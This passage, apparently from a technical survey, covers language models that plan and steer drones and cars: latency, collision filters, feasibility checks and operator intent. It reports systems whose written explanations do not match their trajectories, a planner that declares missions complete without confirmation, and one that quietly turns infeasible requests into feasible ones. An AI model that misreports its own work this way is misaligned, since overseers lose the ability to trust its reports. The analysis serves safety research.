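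| Level | Model's role | Model's output | What the model also needs | Who or what does the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Parser | Start, destination and places of interest | A good prompt | Software for the route, path and trajectory; safety pilot |
| 2 | Route planner | Order of places to visit | Expert feedback | Software for the path and trajectory; safety pilot |
| 3 | Path planner | Waypoints between those places, with altitudes | Airspace information | Software for the trajectory; safety pilot |
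| 4 | Executor | Full trajectory, including take-off and landing patterns | A flight simulator | Safety pilot |
| 5 | Autopilot | Actions and explanations | Air traffic control data | Nobody, unless the model asks a pilot for help |

NELV is at Level 1 because its designers consider general-purpose models not yet good enough for the other jobs. The disadvantage is that the model extracts only predefined fields. If the pilot says "this is an urgent medicine delivery" and there is no field for urgency, the route planner never receives that information. If a snowstorm approaches an airport, the pilot has to remove that airport by hand. A Level 2 model could take both the urgency and the storm into account.

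Yuan and colleagues ran NELV on 2,000 random pairs of US airports. It produced an acceptable plan for 97.4% of medium-range missions and 97.7% of long-range ones. Most failures were paths through restricted airspace, and the software flagged them so that a pilot could correct them.

Those percentages cover only the constraints that the software checks. The long-range missions assume a cruising altitude of about 30,000 feet (9,100 metres), but they use the fuel figures of the Windracers ULTRA, a cargo drone that, according to the same paper, flies no higher than 4,000 metres. A plan could therefore satisfy every checked constraint and still be impossible for that aircraft.

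The levels measure how much the model decides, not how often. A Level 4 model could write a full trajectory before take-off and receive no further information about the scene. Even at Level 5, Yuan and colleagues don't expect the model to move the control surfaces directly, but they do expect it to stabilise the aircraft after a bird strike, then assess the damage and warn other drones. Stabilising the aircraft is better left to the autopilot's fast control loops, because a multicopter could flip over in less time than a language model takes to generate a sentence.

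### Spoken instructions in cars on sale

The Chinese manufacturer Li Auto sells cars that accept spoken driving instructions. According to 42how's *LI Auto i8 Launches*, when the i8 launched in 2025, the company's VLA model could respond to "drive slower" or "change to the right lane" and remember that the driver had previously chosen 80 km/h on a particular road. 42how's *How Is LI Auto Revolutionizing EV Safety with VLA and AES?* (2025) reports that Li Auto released the VLA model in August 2025.

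Later updates extended this to parking. A driver can choose one of the company's charging stations by voice, and the car parks itself and opens its charging port. Gasgoo's *Li Auto OTA 8.2 Update Released, Enhanced VLA Driver Model Launches* reports that this works at over 1,400 stations. In September 2026, Li Auto began sending a second version of the VLA system to nearly a million users whose cars have its more advanced driving hardware, AD Max. Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026) adds that drivers can now give parking instructions through the company's smart glasses.

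These instructions change the car's speed, lane, destination or parking place. Most would fit on a fixed list like the one in the simulated car Jev-AD, which suggests that the main benefit of a VLA model is how the car carries out a manoeuvre rather than the range of instructions it accepts. Li Auto described a more ambitious use in its announcement of an earlier version, *Li Auto unveils next-gen autonomous driving architecture MindVLA*. A passenger in an unfamiliar area could say "Find me a supermarket" and the car would explore until it found one. Requests like this would be hard to reduce to a list, but an announcement is weak evidence that the car can handle them reliably.

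Coverage is limited because features depend on the car's hardware and sometimes on the location, but they need not depend on a radio connection. 凤凰网科技's *理想汽车宣布下半年马赫VLA能力持续进化，Q4对齐特斯拉FSD V14* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Li Auto model that runs entirely in the car and can operate the car's hardware.

### How far a vehicle travels while the model decides

The distance a vehicle covers before it responds is its speed multiplied by the decision time. In the Jev-AD experiments, GPT-6-luna took 2.2 seconds per decision. A car at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h, would travel

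15 × 2.2 = 33 metres

in that time. Hard braking would take roughly another 16 metres. Jev-AD itself, at about a quarter of a second, would cover less than 4 metres before responding.

Where the model runs makes a large difference. Alpamayo-R1 runs in the car. Li Auto says its own system reacts in 0.28 seconds, compared with 0.45 for an average driver, according to 新浪科技's *理想汽车Livis系统反应速度0.28秒超越人类，12月将提升至0.2秒* (2026). At 120 km/h, a car travels about 6 metres in the 0.17 seconds between those times. The company planned to reach 0.2 seconds with an update in December 2026.

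AERIS, the drone system from Lou and colleagues, uses small models at the network edge, on computers near the vehicle such as a ground station. *SkySim* (Shibu, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) is at the slow end of the range. It simulates a drone swarm and sends each request to Google's Gemini in the cloud. Planning took 34 seconds on average for three drones and about 50 for thirty, and sometimes more than 100.

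| System | Where the model runs | Time | Distance at 15 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpamayo-R1 | In the car | 0.099 s | 1.5 m |
| Li Auto (company's figure) | In the car | 0.28 s | 4.2 m |
| AERIS | Network edge | 1.42 s | 21 m |
| SkySim | Cloud | 34–50 s | 510–750 m |

The systems do different jobs (SkySim's model, for instance, has to calculate a position for every drone), so the table doesn't isolate the effect of location. But with a half-minute delay, the model can't help avoid collisions.

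The usual way to reduce the delay is to use a smaller model, which makes more mistakes. Yuan and colleagues measured this trade-off by having models extract places, times and names from ordinary conversations. On a single data-centre processor, the smallest Qwen3.5 model took 0.18 seconds and got 69.7% of the values right, while the largest they tested took 0.74 seconds and got 86.5% right.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualized Autonomous Drone Navigation using LLMs Deployed in Edge-Cloud Computing*, propose that small models near the vehicle issue immediate commands while large ones in the cloud adjust the map and the route. In their tests, Llama 3 8B returned a badly formatted map when asked to block off the area around a school at break time, while the 70B version succeeded. This supports giving the map to the larger model. However, they infer the models' response times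 from their sizes rather than measuring them.

Explanations also take time to generate. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies the reasoning step as the main source of delay in Alpamayo, followed by the step that turns noise into a trajectory.

### Joining slow decisions to fast control

AERIS runs a fast controller beneath its slow language model. The model makes a decision every 2 seconds, and the controller adjusts the flight 50 times a second.

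The decision follows a schema with fields for action mode, waypoint, heading, speed, altitude, the distance at which the waypoint counts as reached, the current step of the instruction and a confidence score. A program called the Communication Hub checks that every field is present and in range. It can also check the waypoint against a grid of occupied space and reject or adjust it if it is unsafe. If a decision is invalid or late, the hub reuses the last valid one.

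This keeps the drone stable when the model falls behind, but an old decision can steer it towards an obstacle that has since appeared. Suppose a crane swings into view just after the camera takes a picture for the model. The model gets its next picture 2 seconds later and takes 1.42 seconds on average to respond. At 5 metres per second, the drone flies 17 metres in that time. The delay is longer if the response misses its deadline. In dense surroundings, more than one cycle in twenty took over 2 seconds, so the controller also needs a limit on how long it can reuse a decision.

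Lou and colleagues tested AERIS on long instructions in simulated cities and open country that it had not encountered in training. A flight counted as a success if the drone stopped within 20 metres of its target. AERIS succeeded in 20.5% of flights, compared with 4.5% for the best earlier method. On a separate set of flights, AERIS succeeded in 25.8% and human pilots in 81.7%.

Much of the improvement came from tracking the drone's progress through the instruction. At each cycle, the hub estimates which step the drone has reached and attaches that step to its messages. Without this tracking, success fell to 5.0% and the average cycle grew to 4.55 seconds.

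Looking again every 2 seconds is evidently not enough for the drone to recover from mistakes. When it missed a landmark, it often failed to work out where it was, whereas human pilots looked around until they got their bearings. In one failed flight, it drifted off course in a narrow corridor and hit an obstacle. The drone came within 20 metres of its target in 31.8% of flights, but in more than a third of those it flew on and finished somewhere else.

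The real flights were much easier. The drone followed instructions over a tabletop landscape with signs as landmarks, while AERIS ran on a ground station beside it.

### Changing unsafe movements as they happen

A check before departure can't cover model output that changes every few moments, so this approach relies on a filter, a kind of wrapper that checks each movement just before the vehicle makes it and changes any that look unsafe.

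SkySim's filter runs 20 times a second and uses a potential field, which treats targets as attractive and nearby drones as repulsive. For a drone at position p with target g, it calculates the velocity

v = (g − p) + Σ 2(0.8 − dⱼ)nⱼ.

The first term pulls the drone towards its target, and does so faster when the target is further away. The sum covers every other drone j less than 0.8 metres away, where dⱼ is the distance to that drone and nⱼ is the direction away from it. The filter then caps the speed at 0.5 metres per second.

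Suppose the model sends two drones to the same point. When each is x metres from it, they are 2x apart, and the pull and the push are equal when

x = 2(0.8 − 2x),

which gives x = 0.32. The drones stop 64 centimetres apart, and neither reaches the point. Shibu and colleagues tried this with ten simulated drones, and also told ten drones to swap places with those opposite. None collided in either test. A separate check rejects any target outside a geofence and makes the drones hold their positions.

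The filter works independently of the model, so the swarm stays safe during a 50-second delay. This is a considerable advantage over relying on the model itself to avoid collisions. The approach only works for vehicles that can wait, such as hovering drones, and not for fixed-wing aircraft or cars on a motorway.

However, the formula repels drones only from each other, not from buildings or wires. Making obstacles repel drones in the same way would not be enough. If a pole stands directly between a drone and its target, and the target is 1 metre beyond the pole, the drone stops 20 centimetres short of the pole and stays there. Shibu and colleagues acknowledge that potential fields can trap a drone like this. If the target is 2 metres beyond the pole, the drone hits the pole, because the pull towards the target there is 2 metres per second and the push away from the pole is at most 1.6.

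This happens because the filter limits the speed only after adding the two terms. If it first limited the pull to 0.5 metres per second, the drone would stop 55 centimetres away. The simulator supplies exact positions, but in real flight an ordinary GPS error of a metre or two would still exceed the 0.8-metre margin.

A more capable safeguard is model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best path over the next few moments, taking obstacles and the vehicle's motion into account. In a 2026 test with a simulated PX4 drone, a language model chose one tested manoeuvre at a time and listed the obstacles, and a model predictive controller calculated the path. When the researcher turned the controller off, the language model still identified the obstacle correctly, but the drone flew towards its target and hit the obstacle. Recognising an obstacle is therefore not enough without software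 that steers around it. The controller also relied on the language model's list of obstacles, so it could not have avoided one that the model missed.

### Whether the explanation matches the movement

The main objection to continuous steering is that it produces no readable command to check. An action library gives a command such as "change left", and a generated program has lines of code, but a vision-language-action (VLA) model produces 64 points every tenth of a second, too fast for a person to review.

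The model also writes its reasons, so a passenger or another program can at least judge whether an explanation such as "slow down for the cyclist" is sensible. This helps only if the explanation reflects what the car is about to do. In Alpamayo, the action expert receives the camera images and the car's recent motion as well as the explanation, so it can produce a good trajectory without using the explanation.

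*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its decision. The paper compares versions of Alpamayo from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The later version often predicted better trajectories even where its explanations were no better or had become worse.

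NVIDIA found a similar problem when it rewarded the model only for good explanations. The average explanation score rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the explanations matched the driving less closely, with the agreement score falling from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised that score to 0.85.

Foutter and colleagues argue that checking whether an explanation matches the final movement isn't enough, because the steps before it can still be wrong. They divided each explanation into a scene description, a justification and a chosen manoeuvre, then checked five links connecting these parts to one another, to the camera image and to the trajectory. They then trained a model called Pinocchio to detect broken links and used its scores as a reward for a driving model. The table shows the results on about 20,000 scenes in Germany.

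| What the training rewarded | Average trajectory error | Explanations that passed all five checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing beyond imitation | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate trajectories | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reasoning like that of experts | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Accurate trajectories and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio helps, but it slightly lowers accuracy, and almost four in ten explanations still fail. The comparison also somewhat favours Pinocchio, because Gemini both labelled its training examples and judged the final results. On each link, Gemini's judgments matched those of most human judges in 87% to 95% of cases.

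The researchers also used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 pictures. Their model got both its explanation and its trajectory right in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of two scenes could easily be chance. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo's explanation was that it would yield, but its trajectory had the car steer without slowing down. Another model's explanation was that it would slow down, but its trajectory had the car speed up.

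These scores are alarmingly low, though they probably exaggerate the danger. None of the models had trained on artificial images, and each test covered a single moment. A car that decides ten times a second might brake at its next decision. Only a test with continuous driving could show whether it would brake in time.

An explanation that passes every check could still be a rationalisation. A stronger test is to change the explanation and see whether the trajectory changes too. If an engineer replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" and the trajectory still goes straight, the words had no effect. Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness this way but consider it impractical to train for directly.

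A better reply to the objection is to check the trajectory and treat the explanation as supplementary. The trajectory consists of 64 numerical points, so a validation stage like Autoware's could test whether it crosses a kerb, exceeds a speed limit or comes too close to another vehicle's predicted position. Code can also confirm that a car ends up in the right-hand lane after "change to the right lane". Compliance is harder to check for "drive as if my grandmother were asleep in the back", where the explanation might be the only clue to how the model interpreted the request.

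### Dependence on training data

A VLA model learns mostly from examples, and it may fail where it has few. NVIDIA drew on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. Yuan and colleagues point out that drones have nothing comparable, because most public drone datasets are aerial pictures for detecting objects, with very little on control or conversations with pilots. Drones also differ from one another more than cars do, so a model trained on aircraft that can hover would be dangerous in one that has to keep moving to stay up.

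A driving model's errors can grow when it is used in another country. Foutter and colleagues trained their models on US roads. The one they rewarded only for accuracy had an average error of 3.75 metres on new US scenes and 4.17 metres on German ones, an increase of 11%. Some of that increase may be because the German scenes were harder, but an unusual mountain road or a temporary diversion is unlikely to be easier.

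These models start with a general knowledge of images and text, which probably helps them recognise a fallen tree or a fire in an unfamiliar place. In AERIS, however, replacing the specially trained models with general ones cut the success rate from 20.5% to 3.3%. For drones, it therefore makes sense to let the model choose where to go next and leave the movements to a conventional controller, which needs a description of the aircraft rather than thousands of hours of recorded flights.

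## Checking the plan against the place and the time

A conventional controller will try to fly to any waypoint it receives, including one beside the wrong bridge or beyond the range of the battery. A wrapper should run a feasibility check before the vehicle moves, to test whether the vehicle can perform the action here and now. All four approaches need this check, because a tag, a generated program, a formula or a trajectory can direct a vehicle to a place it can't reach in time.

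The arithmetic is mostly easy, but getting the right inputs is harder. Han and colleagues point out that a drone may have only local or delayed information, while whether it can do a task depends on its current position, energy, sensing range and radio link.

### Seven checks and five outcomes

A wrapper for a drone could work through a plan in this order:

1. **Valid form.** Code compares each command with the schema and rejects missing parameters, wrong types and values out of range.
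2. **Vehicle state.** The wrapper reads the drone's position, flight mode, battery level and any faults. A drone with a broken camera can fly to a bridge but can't inspect it.
3. **Location anchor.** The wrapper looks up each place name in the semantic map. It continues only if exactly one object matches.
4. **Reachable path.** A route planner looks for a way to the anchor and back that avoids known obstacles.
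5. **Energy.** Code estimates what the whole trip will use, including the effect of the wind, and compares this with the charge left after a reserve.
6. **Forbidden areas.** Code tests the path against geofences, airspace restrictions and temporary closures.
7. **Time window.** Code works out when each step would happen and compares this with any deadline, such as rain, sunset or the end of a permit.

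The order matters because nobody can calculate the energy for a flight to "the north bridge" without knowing which bridge it is. If a closure forces a longer route, the wrapper has to repeat the energy check.

A wrapper can get the vehicle's state from the vehicle. The system in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, for example, has a tool that reads each drone's position, mode and battery. Information about places, obstacles, closures and weather usually comes from maps and forecasts that someone else prepared. In AeroGen, the platform maintains descriptions of flight corridors, obstacles and altitude limits, which Astu and Simmhan designed for reuse across missions. Reuse saves work, but one outdated entry could affect every plan.

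A check can end in more ways than yes or no.

| Outcome | When it is suitable | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | The plan passes with enough margin | The drone takes off |
| Adjust | A small change keeps the operator's purpose | Approach from the west to avoid a crane |
| Refuse with a reason | No version of the plan can work | The bridge is 9 km away and the battery allows 5 km |
| Ask | The choice belongs to the operator | Two bridges have the same name |
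| Replan | A different plan might work | The east side is closed, so the model looks for another viewpoint |

Adjusting is the riskiest of these because the operator may not notice it. For example, PEACE's altitude clamp could send a drone towards a mast. Replanning needs a limit on the number of attempts, after which the wrapper should notify the operator.

### The bridge and the rain

Suppose the operator again asks for an inspection of the north bridge before the rain, but the weather is less favorable and two map entries match, a road bridge 2.4 km away and a footbridge 0.9 km away. The wrapper prompts the operator, who chooses the road bridge.

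If the software picked whichever bridge was feasible, it would wrongly pick the footbridge here, because that trip takes only about 660 seconds and passes every later check.

The drone flies at 12 metres per second through the air, with a 5 metre-per-second headwind on the way out and the same wind behind it on the way back. It photographs the bridge from six positions, at 80 seconds each, so the inspection takes 480 seconds. The total is

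2,400/(12 − 5) + 480 + 2,400/(12 + 5) ≈ 343 + 480 + 141 = 964 seconds.

The usable battery lasts 1,050 seconds, so the plan passes the energy check. Rain is due in 900 seconds, about a minute before the plan would finish, so the plan fails the time check. The wind lengthens the two legs from 400 seconds to 484, because the drone loses more time flying against it than it gains flying with it.

Leaving out one of the six positions cuts the inspection to 400 seconds and the total to 884, so the drone lands 16 seconds before the rain. The wrapper could make this change itself, but it should ask the operator, who may care most about the position it leaves out. If the operator takes 20 seconds to answer, the rain is only 880 seconds away and the shorter plan no longer fits either.

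Small errors in the forecast have the same effect.

| What happens | Flight time | Time until rain | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The forecast is right | 884 s | 900 s | Lands 16 s before the rain |
| The wind is 5.5 m/s instead of 5 | 906 s | 900 s | Lands 6 s after it starts |
| The rain comes a minute early | 884 s | 840 s | Lands 44 s after it starts |

Very few forecasts are accurate to half a metre per second or to the minute, so an approval with 16 seconds to spare is about as likely to be wrong as right. Adding a margin makes the verdict more reliable but rules out more flights. The drone in the action-library example kept 20 minutes between landing and rain, a margin that would rule out this mission. A one-minute margin would leave 356 seconds at the bridge, enough for four positions.

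### Why the model shouldn't do these checks alone

An alternative is to give the model the map, the battery level and the forecast, and have it assess whether the plan is feasible. *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a similar skill in text-only environments. One instruction is to clear a workbench that holds a mug, a 50 kg cable spool and a coffee stain. The instruction doesn't specify that the spool is too heavy for one agent or that the stain needs a cloth.

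The better models succeeded in 85% to 96% of tasks when the instruction fully specified the action. They succeeded in only 29% to 53% of tasks in the hardest category, where the instruction left out facts that determined feasibility, and which combined missing tools, physical limits and cooperation between agents. That range overstates the general effect of omitted facts, because the ten strongest models succeeded 73% to 90% of the time when a task required only finding a tool. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded almost as often when it had to work out that it needed a partner (91.0%) as when the instruction told it to cooperate (92.5%).

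The same ten models scored only 42% to 78% on tasks that required comparing measured properties, such as finding the heaviest of several cups. This result is more worrying for vehicles because flight checks consist largely of comparing numbers, which ordinary code does correctly every time if its inputs are right.

Giving Qwen2.5-72B a complete description of the environment helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Its success on tool tasks rose from 56.4% to 84.0%, since it no longer had to search for the tool, but on tasks where it had to detect that it needed help, its success fell from 65.4% to 42.5%. Wang and colleagues think the irrelevant details hid the relevant ones. None of these tasks involved a vehicle, and newer models would probably do better on them. AeroGen's programs improved greatly when the prompt described the surroundings, but that description covered a single site and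 was much more selective. These results suggest that code should search the full map and pass the model only the facts that affect its plan.

### SPINE and incomplete maps

Path checks are harder when part of the map is missing. *SPINE* (Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner for ground robots in that situation. A user can give it a vague mission such as "Communications are down, why?", and its language model, GPT-4, has to infer that the robot should look for radio towers and inspect them.

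SPINE's semantic map is a network. Its points are places where the robot can stand, and a link between two points means that the robot can travel between them. Objects have links to the points from which they are visible. Software tests each action in a plan against up to three constraints:

- **Syntax:** the action exists and has the right kind of arguments.
- **Reachability:** the current map contains a path to the destination.
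- **Explorable:** the robot can find an obstacle-free way towards a destination that isn't on the map yet.

Before the robot moves, code checks the plan's syntax and whether the robot can reach each location. If an action fails a check, the model receives a message explaining the problem and writes another plan. The message may list the unreachable places and suggest exploring near the closest reachable point. After a set number of failures, the system notifies the user. If the plan passes, the robot carries out the first action, updates the map and sends the changes to the model, which plans again.

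Nobody can test the explorable constraint in advance, so the robot moves towards the destination in stages and looks for a clear path at each one, until it arrives or meets an obstacle. This is a sensible way to handle such plans, and it suits a ground robot that travels at half a metre per second and can stop at any time. A drone can also stop and hover, but every second of exploration drains its battery.

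If the model proposes a blocked point, SPINE adds the closest feasible point to the map instead. This is harmless in an open field, but near a river the closest feasible point may be on the wrong bank.

Ravichandran and colleagues compared SPINE with a robot that received a full map before planning and with one that received step-by-step instructions from a person.

| Method | Success in simulation | Time in simulation | Success on a real robot | Time on a real robot |
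| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPINE, partial map | 94.3% | 537 s | 100% | 1,126 s |
| Full map first, then a plan | 100% | 1,245 s | 100% | 3,701 s |
| Step-by-step instructions | 100% | 523 s | 100% | 1,035 s |

SPINE was nearly as fast as a robot that followed detailed instructions, and it needed one message from the user instead of four or five. The success rates are rough estimates because each mission ran only one to three times. In another test, the checks mattered more as random deletions made the map less complete, because the model tended to invent links and destinations.

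SPINE's failures in simulation involved the radio towers. After finding the first one damaged, it sometimes declared the mission complete without inspecting the second. Every movement in that plan was feasible, and none of the three constraints covers whether the robot has finished the job.

### Old maps and wrong maps

A reachability check depends on an accurate map. In one real test of SPINE, the user was worried that recent construction had affected the route to a dock. The map came from satellite images that predated a new fence across the route, so it still showed the route as open. The robot followed the route, found the fence and reported it. This counted as a success because the mission was to look for obstructions, but a delivery robot with the same map would have failed to deliver.

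Making a new map just before the mission helps. In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025), a drone went ahead to map the roads and objects for a ground robot, which then had to investigate a simulated chemical spill about 100 metres away. The robot failed all three attempts without a map. It succeeded in five of six with the drone's map and in all three with a full map from satellite images.

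The drone's maps still contained errors. When the researchers checked 106 of its road links by hand, 95 were correct, or about 90%. If errors were independent, a route of five links would have only a 59% chance of being entirely real:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

A reachability check would accept the route either way, so the system corrects the map during the drive. If the robot's controller can't find a way along a link within a time limit, software deletes the link and tells the model, which plans a different route. In two longer demonstrations, the software deleted 8 and 15 links.

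This works only for obstacles that the robot can detect. The robot couldn't reliably detect kerbs, puddles and potholes, and a safety operator had to take over when it followed the map into them. It drove itself 90% of the time in one demonstration and 93% in the other. In the earlier SPINE tests, the laser scanner didn't register anything closer than about a metre, so an obstacle could disappear from the map just as the robot was about to hit it. Trying a path to see whether it is clear would be a poor method for a drone, which might hit a wire before detecting it.

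*Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025) combines these ground tests with several others. The robots completed 12 of 14 missions, two of them after a person briefly took over. All four attempts at "I got reports that the bridge was blocked. Go check." succeeded. In one, the robot mapped the bridge and reported a construction cone, a person and a car.

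Both failures happened on a 1.2 km mission. In one, the robot lost its radio link to the model, and in the other, it lost track of its position when wind blew leaves around the laser scanner. Every check that compares the robot's position with a map then becomes unreliable, so a wrapper should also test how certain the position is.

### Similar places and invented coordinates

The same deployments included a drone that planned with a small model on its onboard computer. It got three of four missions right at the first attempt. The fourth was to look for construction in the northern parking lot, and the drone confused that lot with the southern one. A feasibility check would not have caught the mistake, because both lots existed and the drone could reach either.

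Ravichandran and colleagues say the user could easily correct this mistake with another command. That works when the drone only has to look at a parking lot, but the mistake would be harder to correct if the drone were dropping a parcel there. A stronger model would make fewer such mistakes. The researchers trained the small model to imitate GPT-4o, and on 11 short planning tests it succeeded 72.7% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-4o. Code could catch this error with any model by sorting the two lots by latitude and comparing the result with the word "northern" in the request.

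Sometimes the operator describes the place wrongly. In two of the ground missions, the user asked the robot to inspect a black vehicle at the end of a driveway when it was at the beginning. The robot found the vehicle both times. A wrapper that required an exact match would have rejected the mission, so when a description fits nothing on the map, it can be better for the robot to look around or ask the operator.

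Invented coordinates are easier to deal with. SPINE's ordinary travel command accepts only places on the map, so a made-up name fails at once. Its exploration command accepts raw coordinates, and the robot then has to find a way there. The drone's software sends it to the predefined waypoint nearest the requested location. This keeps the drone away from unsafe places, but it replaces an invented location with a real one without reporting an error. It would be safer to reject any request more than, say, 30 metres from the nearest waypoint.

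### When a robot doesn't report back

SPINE-HT extends the planner to mixed teams of robots. In *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence*, Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues (2025) tested it with two wheeled robots, a four-legged robot and a drone. Each behaviour has preconditions, such as a known path or a visible object. Code checks these preconditions before a separate optimiser assigns tasks to robots by ability and distance.

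The teams completed 14 of 16 real missions (87.5%), but with so few missions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 97%. In simulation, SPINE-HT completed 22 of 24 missions. COHERENT, an earlier system that does not formally check its plans, completed 10. A version of SPINE-HT without feedback failed all six of its missions.

The two kinds of failure in the real missions have very different consequences. In one mission, the model tried to send a robot to an infeasible point. The check rejected the point and returned an error message, but the model couldn't find an alternative within the allowed attempts, so the mission failed. In another, a robot didn't reach its destination and sent no update. The planner treated the task as complete and ended the mission, so the user would have wrongly believed that the robot had completed it.

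A wrapper can prevent this by treating a missing confirmation as a failure. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* gives some of its models tools that wait until a drone's observed state confirms that it has armed, arrived or landed, so the next step depends on evidence that the previous one worked.

SPINE-HT also shows that a check covers only the conditions someone has encoded. In one simulated mission, robots had to stay within 30 metres of each other to communicate. The instructions included this limit, but the planner still relied on communication between robots that were further apart. The listed preconditions concern paths and visible objects, not the distance between robots.

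### Roads, airspace and time together

Drones and cars that work together need a place that suits both and a schedule that both can keep. *AURORA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks roads, airspace and timing together. The system creates simulated scenarios from natural-language requests and does not control real vehicles.

The model first converts the request into a structured description of the vehicles, events and conditions for success. Each value has a label that records whether the user stated it, the model inferred it or the software supplied a default. Ordinary code then looks for a location anchor and gives each candidate place on the road a score:

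score = (road + airspace + visibility + communication) / 4.

The four terms measure how well the road suits the event, how much room the drone has, whether it can see the scene and whether radio messages will get through. An average like this lets good scores make up for a bad one. A place that scores 1 on three terms and 0 on airspace gets 0.75 and beats a place that scores 0.7 on everything. AURORA reduces this risk by also checking the drone's route against a grid of obstacle heights and moving any blocked waypoint.

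For timing, the software sets a minimum and a maximum gap between pairs of events. If event i happens at time tᵢ and event j at tⱼ, then

l ≤ tⱼ − tᵢ ≤ u.

The original bridge plan would have four such limits. The drone needs at least 343 seconds to arrive, 480 to take its photographs and 141 to return, and it must land within 900 seconds of take-off. The three minimums add up to 964 seconds, so no schedule satisfies all four limits. Code can detect this before the drone leaves. The method is more useful with several vehicles, where contradictions are harder to spot.

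Wu and colleagues tested AURORA on 50 requests with each of five language models. With the structured description and fixed software to run it, every scenario ran to completion, but 34% to 58% failed to do what the request required. The next table shows the success rates averaged over the five models.

| Checks | Requests that met every condition |
| --- | --- |
| None beyond the structured description | 55.6% |
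| Feasibility checks before the run | 57.6% |
| Feasibility checks, monitoring during the run, and repair | 73.6% |

Checks before the run made almost no difference to the success rate on average, and with two of the models it fell slightly. Most of the failures depended on what happened during the run. For example, a drone might start in the right place but take too long to catch up with the bus it was meant to follow. With checks only before departure, many approved plans are likely to fail.

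AURORA can repair a scenario and run it again, so much of the later improvement isn't available to a real vehicle. Repair also took a median of 194 to 249 seconds, depending on the model, which would use up about a quarter of the time before the rain.

Another weakness is that AURORA rarely refuses a request. Five of the 50 requests were deliberately infeasible, but the full system ran all 50 scenarios with three of the models and rejected only one with each of the other two. It must therefore have changed at least four of the five infeasible requests into feasible ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may reinterpret an infeasible request and that a repair may relax the condition for success.

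The labels on each value could help here. AURORA uses them to discourage, but not forbid, changes to values that the user stated. A wrapper for a real drone could be stricter. It might shorten a default hover time without asking, but it should ask before changing a deadline that the operator stated, such as "before the rain".

### Conditions that change after approval

Even a correct approval can go out of date. Astu and colleagues limit AeroEval's approvals to the mission and environment tested, and say the test's assumptions must still hold when the drone flies. They also require supervision of real flights.

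One way to enforce this is to give every approval an expiry time. The shortened bridge plan takes 884 seconds and the rain is 900 seconds away, so its approval should expire after 16 seconds. If the drone hasn't taken off by then, the wrapper has to check again.

The facts behind the approval also need expiry times, and the approval should expire as soon as any of those facts does. A bridge's position is valid for years, an airspace notice perhaps for hours, a wind measurement for minutes and a person's position for only seconds. If the drone must stay 30 metres from people and detects someone 50 metres away, that person could walk into the protected zone in about 14 seconds.

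Rechecking before each step is even more useful because it lets the drone complete part of a mission. If the wind is 5.5 metres per second instead of 5, the drone reaches the bridge after 369 seconds and needs 137 to get home, so it must leave by 763 seconds to land before the rain. After four positions it has been flying for 689 seconds, and photographing a fifth would take until 769 seconds. A wrapper that rechecks at this point sends the drone home with four sets of photographs and 74 seconds to spare. Without the recheck, the drone would photograph all five positions and land after the rain had started.

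Existing systems do some of this. SPINE replans after each action, and AURORA's drones start the next step once they reach the required altitude, rather than after a fixed time. In PEACE, Uysal and colleagues give the model an updated description of the drone and its surroundings whenever it replans, but it replans only after a command fails.

To handle hazards that aren't on any map, *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) uses a vision-language model to write safety rules during the mission from what the robot's camera shows, without prior knowledge of the place. A rule might keep the robot away from the area around an object that suggests danger nearby. This extends the check on forbidden areas to new hazards, but only those the model recognises.

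Checks repeated in flight must also cover the return leg, because a drone that fails a check halfway through a mission can't stay where it is. Suppose the wind is 5 metres per second, as forecast, but reverses as the drone finishes its fifth position, 743 seconds after take-off. The return leg now takes 343 seconds instead of 141, and only 307 seconds of usable battery remain, so the drone has to use its reserve. If the wrapper had required enough charge to return against that wind, it would have sent the drone home after four positions. The drone would then have been more than halfway back when the wind reversed, and would have landed after about 892 seconds, just before the rain, with its reserve intact.

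## Whether the command is what the operator meant

A command can be valid, feasible and safe without being what the operator meant. Suppose the operator is worried about cracks under a bridge deck, but the drone photographs the sides of the bridge. Even if it lands before the rain with its battery reserve intact, the photographs are useless and someone will have to fly the mission again.

### Five kinds of misreading

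| Error | Instruction | Command | What the operator wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague words | "Check the area" | Photograph a 200-metre square from 60 m up | A close look for people in the car park |
| Missing condition | "Photograph the school roof" | Take off now | A flight after the children have gone home |
| Reference with two readings | "Go back to the tower" | Fly to the radio tower | The water tower |
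| Wrong order of steps | "Deliver the parcel after you scan the landing pad" | Deliver, then scan | Scan, then deliver |
| Goal replaced by something easier to express | "Find out whether the roof leaks" | Photograph the roof | Signs of damp, perhaps from a thermal camera |

A language model is most likely to replace the operator's goal with a different one when the vehicle has few commands. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a simulated car with three commands: fast, comfort and stop. A language model maps whatever the passenger says to one of them. The stop command halts the car immediately, so if a passenger says "stop at the next pharmacy", the car could brake in the middle of the road.

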